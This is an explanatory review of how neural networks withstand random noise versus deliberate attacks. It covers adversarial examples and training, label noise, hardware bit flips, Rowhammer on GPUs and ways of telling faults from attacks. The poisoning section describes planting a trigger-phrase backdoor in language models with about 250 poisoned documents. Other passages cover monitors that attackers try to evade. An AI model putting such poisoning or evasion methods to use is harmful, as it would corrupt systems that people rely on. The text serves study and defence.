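Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which 1 per cent of noisy copies failed, then searched for the closest error they could find. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, the network classified 0.1 per cent of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. But when they searched for any wrong answer,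 they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula seems to predict roughly how near a given error region is, but other regions can be much nearer.

A theorem about Gaussian noise supports part of the argument without assuming that the boundary is flat. For any model, if a share $\mu$ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image cause errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given $\mu$, no boundary does better than a flat one. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image itself, for which the evidence is still the measurements. In one known exception to the link between noise and chosen disturbances, a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits got better at withstanding small chosen changes but no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

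### Why the boundary is so close

The geometry relates two distances but doesn't explain why a network makes errors in those directions at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces these errors to *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the data but that people don't perceive and a tiny change can reverse. A detector might learn a faint texture that happens to accompany pedestrians. An attacker who removes that texture changes what the detector relies on without changing what people see.

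The main evidence comes from a training experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered each training image slightly so that a network misclassified it as another, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the photographs just look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The alterations must have carried real information about the classes, since the labels matched nothing else in the images.

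Some researchers doubt that this explains all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Crawford and colleagues keep the idea but add a second category, the *adversarial bug*, which exploits a quirk of one particular network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks the same way from different random starting weights and checked whether the altered images also changed those networks' answers. When the attack could change pixel values by at most 1/255, 64 per cent of the successful alterations barely affected the other networks. At 8/255, that share was 0.2 per cent. So the weakest attacks mostly exploit quirks, while stronger ones mostly exploit features that similar networks share.

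This matters for a moving car. Crawford and colleagues made a set of images that fooled one network but not its siblings, and then applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. The network returned to the correct answer for 86 per cent of them. Images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's chosen label 95 per cent of the time. A pedestrian's image also shifts and grows as the car approaches, so bugs would probably vanish within a few frames while feature-based attacks might last. (The networks had trained with the same crops and rotations, which may have made them unusually good at recovering.)

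The geometric account and the feature account seem compatible. Non-robust features could explain why the boundary runs so close to ordinary images, and the formula would then describe how often random noise crosses it. Bugs fit the formula less obviously. All of this evidence comes from classifying standard photographs, and none of these studies tested a pedestrian detector.

### Training against one kind of disturbance

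Developers can harden a network against noise by adding noise to its training images. The counterpart against attackers is *adversarial training*. For each training image, the program searches for the most damaging change within the allowed set, and then adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the answer is:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

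Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. Crawford and colleagues compared the two training methods on CIFAR-10 with a common type of image network. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly without an attack and under attacks of increasing size.

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
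| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 14.2 |

The gain in protection is large, but the error rate without any attack doubles from 5.9 to 12.2 per cent. If a carmaker's detector showed the same effect, it would make twice as many ordinary mistakes on every drive, in return for protection against an attacker who may never appear. The protection also weakens quickly when the attacker uses larger changes.

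The figures for the attacked network are also optimistic, because they come from one attack method and a better one might find more errors. Mohseni and colleagues recommend testing with a set of strong and varied attacks, such as AutoAttack. They also warn that a defence can make an attack fail by hiding the information the attack uses to search, without removing the errors. Only a proof could rule out errors that no attack has found.

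RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy. Muthukumar and colleagues reported in February 2025 that progress towards 100 per cent had levelled off in recent years, and that more data, larger models and more computing power might not close the gap. They also doubt that 100 per cent is the right goal. If the limit on the size of a change is high enough to include every harmless blur, it also includes changes that turn the object into something else, and a model that gave the same answer after such a change would be wrong.

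Whether protection against attacks also protects against accidents is a separate question. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for everyday disturbances. It applies 15 *common corruptions*, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog, low contrast and image compression, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues ran this test on networks trained with Gaussian noise and on one trained adversarially.

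The protection carried over, but unevenly. On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy across the corruptions that could be tested, excluding Gaussian noise itself, from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent. Roughly two thirds of that gain came from two related kinds of noise. For one of these, impulse noise, which resembles scattered faulty pixels, accuracy rose from 38.0 to 66.4 per cent. Accuracy also rose clearly for pixelated images and one kind of blur, but in fog it fell from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped more than noise training against blur, but it also reduced accuracy in fog and lowered it from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent at the most severe loss of contrast. Training with Gaussian noise also gave moderate protection against small chosen changes.

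This result matters for the example car because fog is far more common than attackers, and a detector hardened against small chosen changes might work less well in fog. Even a disturbance that nobody would think to test can matter. One of the noise-trained networks classified 57 per cent of images correctly at the highest level of Gaussian noise, but only 10 per cent when the same images had gone through ordinary JPEG compression, which makes a difference that a person can hardly see.

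Noise tests have one use against attackers, which is to expose bad defences early. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Noise is easy to generate, so a developer can run the same check early in development. Passing it proves little, because of the 170-fold gap between the random and the chosen change.

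### Random labels and poisoned documents

The same contrast appears in training data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added randomly labelled copies of images to correctly labelled datasets. With 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, a network still recognised over 90 per cent of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 85 per cent with ten randomly labelled images for every clean one.

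The random labels roughly cancel out because the wrong ones push the weights in different directions, leaving the small, consistent push from the correct labels. This works only with enough clean data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The correct label also has to remain the most common one for its class.

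Rolnick and colleagues assume no adversary. They also let wrong labels depend on an image's true class but not on the image itself, so their result doesn't cover every honest mistake. For example, annotators might consistently label people in wheelchairs as "vehicle" without meaning any harm. Those labels would all train the model to make the same error, and many correctly labelled images of people walking wouldn't correct it.

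Language models similarly tolerate random text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on web text mixed with random *tokens*, the word fragments that these models process. With 20 per cent random tokens, the model's loss on clean text rose by only about 1 per cent. Its average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.3 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the model trained on clean data. Larger training runs may tolerate noise less well. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes training runs with random tokens mixed into part of the data for Llama 4, and records how often the loss diverged instead of settling. When the noise was drawn from five different tokens, the choice of tokens made little difference.

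Whether an attack with poisoned text works depends on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, run by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

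One hundred documents did not have this effect, but 250 did at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, or about 420,000 tokens. The random text that barely affected GPT-2 contained well over a billion tokens.

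Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Ru and colleagues measured average performance, which a backdoor barely changes. When Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during *fine-tuning*, the later and smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant, the models performed about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

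The reason the number stays constant is less certain. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned documents in the way that correct labels contradict random ones for the same kind of image. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken one of the backdoors, so the advantage isn't permanent in every case.

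The experiment's backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. Poisoning favours the defender more than altering inputs does, because the attacker has to commit before training and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Someone who alters an image can study the finished detector first.

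## What happens when memory or processors corrupt a model?

The effects of accidents and attacks are easier to compare fairly for bit flips than for camera noise and an attacker's pattern, which are different kinds of disturbance. Computers store a model's weights as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a flip turns one into the other. Flipping a given bit leaves the detector with the same wrong weight whether a cosmic ray or an attacker caused it, so any extra harm from an attacker must come from which bits flip, how many, and when.

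### How hardware fails

Hardware faults can be transient, permanent or intermittent. A typical transient fault is the *soft error*, in which an energetic particle changes a stored value without damaging the chip. The value stays wrong only until a program overwrites it. A typical permanent fault is a memory cell stuck at 0 because of a manufacturing defect or wear. *Intermittent* faults come and go, often because a weak component fails only when the chip is hot or heavily loaded.

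Some faults trigger an error signal, and the computer can then stop or try again. Others cause *silent data corruption*, a wrong result without any signal. In the example car, the detector could keep reporting an empty road without a warning light coming on.

### One bit in a weight

Suppose the detector stores its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit $s$ gives the sign, eight bits form the exponent $e$, and 23 bits form the fraction $f$:

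$$w = (-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. The effect of a flip depends on where it lands:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

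Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is harmless. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, and that one weight can dominate everything the network computes. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a trained network, so a flip there nearly always makes the weight larger. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks the weight, and a network with millions of weights usually still works without one of them.

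The damage from a flipped bit also depends on the number format. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Many developers compress models further by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127. No flip can push such a weight out of that range, so a single flip does limited damage.

Researchers use *fault injection*, the deliberate introduction of faults, to measure how much damage bit flips do in practice. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) designed the experiment in *GPUHammer* to demonstrate an attack, but it also works as a fault-injection study. They could flip bits at only a few fixed positions in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Before each attempt, they moved the model a random distance in memory so that the flip hit a different weight but the same bit position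 within it.

One experiment flipped bits in the 16-bit weights of five image classifiers, with 50 attempts for each. When the highest exponent bit was flipped, the most damaging attempt on each classifier cut its accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Flipping a fraction bit never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

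Within eight attempts, one flip destroyed almost all of the accuracy, which gives a crude estimate of the risk from accidents. A random flip has a one in sixteen chance of landing on the highest exponent bit, and perhaps one in eight of those flips is ruinous, so roughly one random flip in a hundred could wreck a 16-bit classifier. The estimate rests on very few runs, but it suggests that random flips are more harmful than random noise in an image.

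The flip's position in the network also matters. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) cites earlier work in which the lower layers, near the input, were much more fragile than the higher ones. The paper's own experiment simulates permanent faults by setting a growing share of weights to zero in a small network that reads handwritten digits. With 40 per cent of its weights stuck at zero, an adversarially trained network's average accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 70 per cent. The standard deviation across five runs was 31 percentage points, because accuracy depended heavily on which weights failed.

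The adversarially trained network also began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than a network trained normally. If this holds for larger networks, a carmaker that trains its detector to resist altered images would also make it more sensitive to failing memory. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that stuck weights push the decision boundary back towards the data, but they haven't confirmed this.

A different problem arises in *analog* chips that store weights as electrical conductances, where every weight can be slightly wrong at once. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, simulated such errors with random noise scaled to the size of the weights. At a noise setting of 0.05, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 79 to 56 per cent. Adding somewhat stronger noise during training raised accuracy at that setting to 71 per cent. Training against an approximate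 worst-case change to the weights worked even better for small errors, but did poorly when the errors were large. In this case, protection against deliberately harmful changes also helped against random errors, provided they were small.

### Silent corruption in large training runs

Large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare hardware faults turn up in them. In 2024, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025).

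Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, so six corruption events in 54 days would amount to about one per 390 years of a single GPU's operation. A fleet of a million cars with equally reliable chips, each driving an hour a day, would have one event every three or four days. The real figure could be very different because car chips differ from data-centre GPUs and run under different conditions. Meta's count also includes only the corruption that somebody noticed.

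Most earlier research used simulated faults, which may not resemble real ones. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some of these machines had worked correctly until customers used them for training. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both, using software that fixes the order of every calculation. Healthy machines running this software produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from faulty hardware.

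Error rates varied widely among the faulty machines. On the worst, nearly 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines showed no errors in that test. The errors often came in bursts. They had little effect on the *gradient*, the set of adjustments that training computes for the weights at each step, changing it by no more than 5.1 per cent of its size.

Over a longer period of training, the weights on the faulty machines diverged from those on the healthy one, but the loss curves were almost identical. Training seems to have produced different weights that work about equally well. When the team fine-tuned a language model to answer questions, most faulty machines produced models as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers from these models differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered.

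On a reading-comprehension task, the loss on one faulty machine jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every test question wrong. The healthy machine's model scored 91 per cent. Two other machines had similar jumps halfway through, but their models recovered. The machine behind the failed run produced normal models for other tasks, so the damage depended heavily on timing.

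Monitoring the loss is not enough to rule out corruption. On one machine with frequent errors, the loss curve stayed in line with that of a healthy machine. The problem may also be worse than the experiment showed, because the detailed measurements reduced the load on the chips, and some faults appear mainly under load.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that silent data corruption can cause brief jumps in the loss, lasting changes to the weights, and invalid values that spread through the calculation. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied the two halves of a training step separately. While the model computes its output, a fault does lasting harm mainly in the part that decides which words should influence one another. While the program computes the gradient, the fault's location matters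 less than the size of the numbers involved, as given by their exponents. They tested models of about a billion weights or fewer, and larger ones might behave differently.

### When someone chooses the flips

Training can absorb many random errors, but very few deliberately chosen ones can make a finished model fail. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on a compressed version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 of those bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. The paper also cites a language model with a billion weights that collapsed after fewer than ten bit flips.

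There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million. More than one of these sets would presumably ruin the model, but such sets must be rare if a compressed network tolerates a handful of random flips. Choosing the bits helps an attacker less when the weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers, because a single random flip can then make the model fail.

An attacker also needs a way to flip bits. One way is to exploit *Rowhammer*, a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells makes their neighbours lose charge. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before Lin and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested.

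The attack on the image classifiers required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with both sets of data in the same section of memory and error correction turned off. The team found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to corrupt, so they kept trying until a flip did enough damage. Fifty attempts took about half an hour.

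Attackers can meet these conditions on some shared computers. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with error correction off by default, because error correction can slow the card by up to 10 per cent and takes up 6 per cent of its memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers tested 25 cards with the same type of memory, GDDR6, and found most vulnerable. They couldn't compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

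The example car seems less exposed, since strangers can't normally run programs on its computer. An attacker would first need to break into the computer or get physical access to the chip.

### Error-correcting codes

An *error-correcting code* (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data so that the hardware can detect and repair bit flips. The code on the A6000 appears to add 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data. It repairs one flip in such a group and detects two. With three or more, the hardware can make a wrong repair and leave incorrect data without reporting an error.

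The protection is strong when flips are rare and independent. If each of the 136 bits flips with a small probability $p$ between two checks, the chances of one and of two flips in the same group are roughly

$$P_1 \approx 136\,p, \qquad P_2 \approx \binom{136}{2}p^2 = 9{,}180\,p^2.$$

For $p = 10^{-12}$, two flips in one group are about 15 billion times less likely than one.

Error correction may not be a sufficient defence against Rowhammer on GPUs, although in 2025 Lin and colleagues recommended it and AMD's *GPUHammer* notice assured customers that it would fix or report such corruption. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the 2025 attack. With error correction off, they found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three, across four card models.

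The flips didn't need precise aim. A rough calculation from the published counts shows that scattering the same number of flips at random over the same memory would put two flips in about 335 groups, close to the 387 observed. The number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so an attacker who causes enough of them can overwhelm a code designed for rare flips.

With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one made the card unusable until a reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. The team also gained administrator rights on a protected machine. They did not test whether the attack could lower a model's accuracy under these conditions.

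ECC still helps against such an attacker, because it repairs single flips and turns most others into a crash. In the example car, a crash makes the system unavailable but gives it a chance to warn the driver. NVIDIA's updated guidance, summarised by the research-computing network OSG (2026), still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors. A sudden rise in corrected errors may be an early sign of an attack, although worn memory can also cause such a rise.

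### Range checks and other tests of plausibility

A range check compares a network's *activations* (its intermediate values) with the range engineers observed during testing. It can cut off or reject values outside that range. A weight of 10³⁸ will usually produce activations far outside it, so the check is well suited to catching the worst accidental bit flips.

The range check works however many bits flipped, so the flips need not be independent. It assumes that harmful errors produce extreme values. Accidental flips in floating-point weights often do, but an attacker can look for a combination of flips that changes the answer while keeping every value within bounds. This is easier in compressed models because their weights cannot leave the normal range.

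Rahaman and colleagues monitor more than the range, collecting statistics on each layer's activations, such as how many are zero. A small trained detector then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. They report a detection accuracy of up to 98 per cent for image models and between 74 and 95 per cent for language models, in tests that included attackers who adapt to the defence. The monitor slows the model by about 10 per cent, regardless of the number of flips. However, the measured accuracy isn't guaranteed, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to evade the monitor only once.

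### Checksums on matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If $C = AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top} C = (\mathbf{1}^{\top} A)\,B.$$

The left side adds up each column of the result. The right side gives the same sums by a much shorter calculation, so a mismatch reveals an error in the multiplication.

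Computers round real numbers, so the two sides of a checksum comparison can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Engineers therefore have to allow some tolerance, and errors smaller than that tolerance can go undetected. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not reliably detect corruption.

The check also misses errors that cancel within a column. This is unlikely if the errors are random and independent, but an attacker who controls several entries could arrange it. Replacing the 1s with secret random numbers, drawn after the multiplication, would prevent this because the attacker couldn't know which errors will cancel. Neither version detects a flip that has already changed the stored weights in $A$, because the computer correctly multiplies the wrong matrix and the sums agree.

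### Repeated computation

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results works well for detecting transient faults, because they are unlikely to cause the same error both times. A permanent fault can repeat its error if both runs use the same chip, so the second run should use different hardware. Ma and colleagues think recomputation is probably the most reliable way to detect silent corruption in training. They suggest adding a group of machines that repeats a different part of the work at each step.

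Others save computation by recomputing selectively. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat only the latest training step, and only when an update to the weights looks suspicious. Xia and colleagues always recompute the most vulnerable part of the model and protect the rest with measures that need less computation, which increases the running time by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

Running a model twice and comparing the answers does not detect bit flips chosen by an attacker if both runs read the same corrupted weights, because both give the same wrong answer. If each run used its own copy of the weights in separate memory, the attacker would have to corrupt both copies in the same way to avoid detection. Two copies of one model still make the same mistakes, so some designs use different models instead.

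### Integrity checks on weights

A carmaker can compute a cryptographic *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights before release, and the car can recompute it at intervals and check that it matches. A simple sum of all the weights would catch most random bit flips, but an attacker could choose flips that leave the sum unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same cryptographic hash, so its protection doesn't depend on errors being random or independent.

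The hash check depends on the attacker being unable to change the stored fingerprint or the program that checks it. Reading all the weights takes too long to do for every image, so a flipped bit can do harm before the next check. If the fingerprints don't match, the car can reload a clean copy of the weights, provided it keeps one where the same fault or attacker can't reach it. The hash can't detect errors in the calculation itself, or a backdoor that was already in the weights when the carmaker computed the fingerprint.

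## Can one tell whether a failure was an accident or an attack?

When a car's weight file no longer matches its fingerprint, engineers know that some bits have changed, but not whether radiation or an intruder changed them. The right response depends on the cause. After an accident, the carmaker reloads the weights and replaces a worn memory chip, or corrects some labels and retrains. After an attack, it also has to isolate the affected computer, find out how the intruder got in, and expect another attempt, perhaps on every car of the same model. In that case it should not reload the weights straight away, because that destroys evidence.

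Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that operators who mistake an attack for a fault respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. If operators instead mistake a fault for an attack, they may look for an intruder while the broken part stays in service.

To tell an accident from an attack, an investigator has to notice the failure, identify its mechanism, and establish what anyone intended. The failure can be hard to notice because a detector that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as it does for an empty road. The mechanism might be flipped bits, an altered image or a gap in the training data. Evidence of a person's intent is often outside the car, though the mechanism is sometimes a strong clue. For example, chance hardly ever produces a tiny pixel change that moves an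 image directly toward the nearest input the model misclassifies. But a single flipped bit or wrong label is little evidence of anyone's intent. Most of the classifiers that researchers have built for this problem identify a mechanism rather than intent, even where the researchers describe the result as "intentional" or "unintentional".

### Hardware faults and altered images

In *split computing*, a small device such as a car's processor runs the first layers of a network and sends its intermediate values by radio to a server, which runs the rest. If those values are corrupted, the device may be failing, or someone may be feeding it altered images. *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained to tell the two apart. The distinction matters because the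 two causes call for different responses. In the paper's example, if the car's hardware has failed, the car can send its raw sensor data and leave all the processing to the server. If someone is tampering with the connection, the car can encrypt it and meanwhile run a smaller, less accurate network on board.

The team started from 50 ImageNet photographs. To simulate faults, they flipped bits in the intermediate values in the pattern that a damaged GPU would cause, corrupting between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the values. To simulate attacks, they altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps aimed at changing the network's final answer. They then trained a classifier for each of five versions of the network that compress the transmitted values to different degrees. The best classifier was right in 93.91 per cent of cases and the worst in 75.91 per cent, a difference the researchers could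 not yet explain.

The 93.91 per cent figure probably overstates the classifier's performance. Thousands of samples came from the same 50 photographs, so the test set probably contained corrupted versions of photographs used in training. Faults and attacks were also equally common in the data, and the classifier did not have to recognise uncorrupted inputs. Most versions of the classifier mistook faults for attacks more often than the reverse, which the team suspects may be due to the small number of photographs.

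The same group fixed some of this in a larger study, *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,500 photographs and added a third verdict, "clean". They recommend the version that sends three channels of values. Its classifier added 31 per cent to the number of calculations and reached an F1 score of 97.84 per cent. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses in one number. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier gave each verdict.

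| True state | Verdict: clean | Verdict: fault | Verdict: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.58 | 0.00 | 4.42 |
| Hardware fault | 1.27 | 96.69 | 2.04 |
| Altered image | 2.01 | 0.03 | 97.96 |

Hardly any attacks were mistaken for faults. The simulated faults changed the values drastically, giving them a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.70 for clean images and 0.74 for altered ones. Because attacks are much closer to normal operation, most of the confusion is between altered and clean images. The faults may also have been easier to recognise than real ones, because the team flipped only the upper bits of each number, where a flip does the most damage.

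The 4.42 per cent false-alarm rate is a serious problem in a car. If a car checked ten images a second and the errors were independent, it would falsely report an attack about every two seconds on an ordinary drive.

The classifier's labels also don't show whether a failure was deliberate. "Fault" here means flipped bits and "attack" means an altered image, but attackers can flip bits too. If someone used Rowhammer on the car's processor, the classifier would probably report a hardware fault. That label would correctly describe the mechanism, but it would lead the carmaker to replace a chip that was vulnerable rather than damaged. An intruder on the radio link could also change the transmitted values in the same pattern as a damaged chip. The 2026 study excludes this case by assuming that nobody interferes with the connection.

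### Which noise counts as intentional?

Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, built a detector that sorts photographs into original, attacked and accidentally noisy. It is trained on five versions of each photograph: the original, two altered by attacks, and two with random noise. Training pushes these five groups apart in the detector's internal representation, and a few extra layers classify a new image by its position there.

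On 19,962 test photographs of faces, the detector recognised at least 99.5 per cent of the images from each attack, including three attacks that were absent from its training. It recognised 91 per cent of the images with Gaussian noise and 94 per cent of those with speckle noise, which was also new to it. However, the three new attacks were closely related to those it had trained on. In a smaller collection of faces, it recognised only 84 per cent of the images from CW, another new attack.

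These results apply more to filtering images before a model uses them than to explaining a failure afterwards. The model predicted gender from faces. One attack reduced its accuracy from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent, while Gaussian noise only reduced it to 97.8 per cent. The model therefore still classified nearly all the noisy test images correctly, but an investigator has to explain the few it got wrong. Nobody has shown that the detector works equally well on those.

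An attacker can also use ordinary noise. Suppose random noise makes the pedestrian detector fail on 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker who can test copies on the detector needs about a hundred tries, on average, to find one that fails, and can then use it. A classifier that recognises types of noise would label the noise in that copy unintentional, because it came from a random number generator and nothing in the image shows that the attacker selected it deliberately.

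*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary between attack and accident differently, using a detector that compares two representations of an image. The first is the network's own. To produce the second, the program rounds every pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, choosing the direction from a list of secret bits. A brightness of 0.38, for example, becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 38 lies between the primes 37 and 41. An attack should disturb the two representations in different ways, and the detector looks for the mismatch. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified more than 95 per cent of images as clean or attacked for twelve of thirteen attacks.

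The thirteenth was Gaussian blur, at 85.7 per cent. The attacks also include a rotation by eight degrees and a change to five random pixels. A dirty lens can blur an image, a loose camera mount can rotate it, and a worn sensor can have five bad pixels. A carmaker may well want to reject such images, but it would be wrong to call them attacks when a fault caused them.

Kaul and colleagues also tested whether harmless corruption sets off the detector. The benchmark they used contains many corruptions, including fog and several blurs, but they report a result only for Gaussian noise, with an accuracy of 96.43 per cent. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't mistake natural corruption for an attack, but a result for one kind of noise is weak evidence for that. They also don't state whether a noisy image counted as correctly classified when the detector let it pass or when it flagged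 it.

### One attack in a hundred

Suppose a classifier is right 94 per cent of the time, for accidents and attacks alike, and one corruption in a hundred is an attack. Out of 10,000 corruptions, 100 are attacks, and the classifier recognises 94 of them. It also calls 594 of the 9,900 accidents attacks. Only 94 of its 688 "attack" verdicts are therefore correct:

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{verdict of attack}) = \frac{0.94 \times 0.01}{0.94 \times 0.01 + 0.06 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

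The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of corruptions that are attacks | "Attack" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The top row matches the 2025 experiment on split computing, where half of the corruptions were attacks. In a real fleet, attacks will probably make up a much smaller share of corruptions, as in the lower rows. Clean images misclassified as attacks would make an "attack" verdict even less reliable. If one image in 10,000 came from an attack and nearly all the others were clean, only about one in 450 of the three-channel classifier's "attack" verdicts would be correct.

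"Accident" verdicts look much more reliable, since 9,306 of 9,312 are correct in the example, but that is mostly because accidents are so common. The classifier still misses six of every hundred attacks.

Nobody knows what share of a pedestrian detector's failures are caused by attacks, and that share wouldn't stay constant. It might be zero for years and then jump in a week because someone has published a pattern that fools the detector. An engineer can still use a verdict of "attack" that is right 14 per cent of the time, because it raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 14 per cent. That is enough to justify copying the weights before reloading them, which takes little effort, but not accusing anyone or taking a fleet off the road.

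Combining sources gives better evidence. A verdict from the 94 per cent classifier multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.94/0.06, or about 16. A second verdict with the same accuracy and independent errors would multiply them by 16 again, bringing the probability to about 71 per cent. But two classifiers that read the same intermediate values would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second source should be something else, such as an access log.

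All these figures also apply only to attackers who don't try to make their attacks look like accidents. Neither of the split-computing studies tested an attack aimed at the classifier. In 2026, Esposito and colleagues attributed some of the missed attacks to the attack making its results look as much like clean ones as possible. However, the procedure they describe only increases the overall size of the intermediate values until the answer changes, and nothing in it favors results that look clean or like a fault. The attacks that Jain and colleagues describe don't take the detector into account either.

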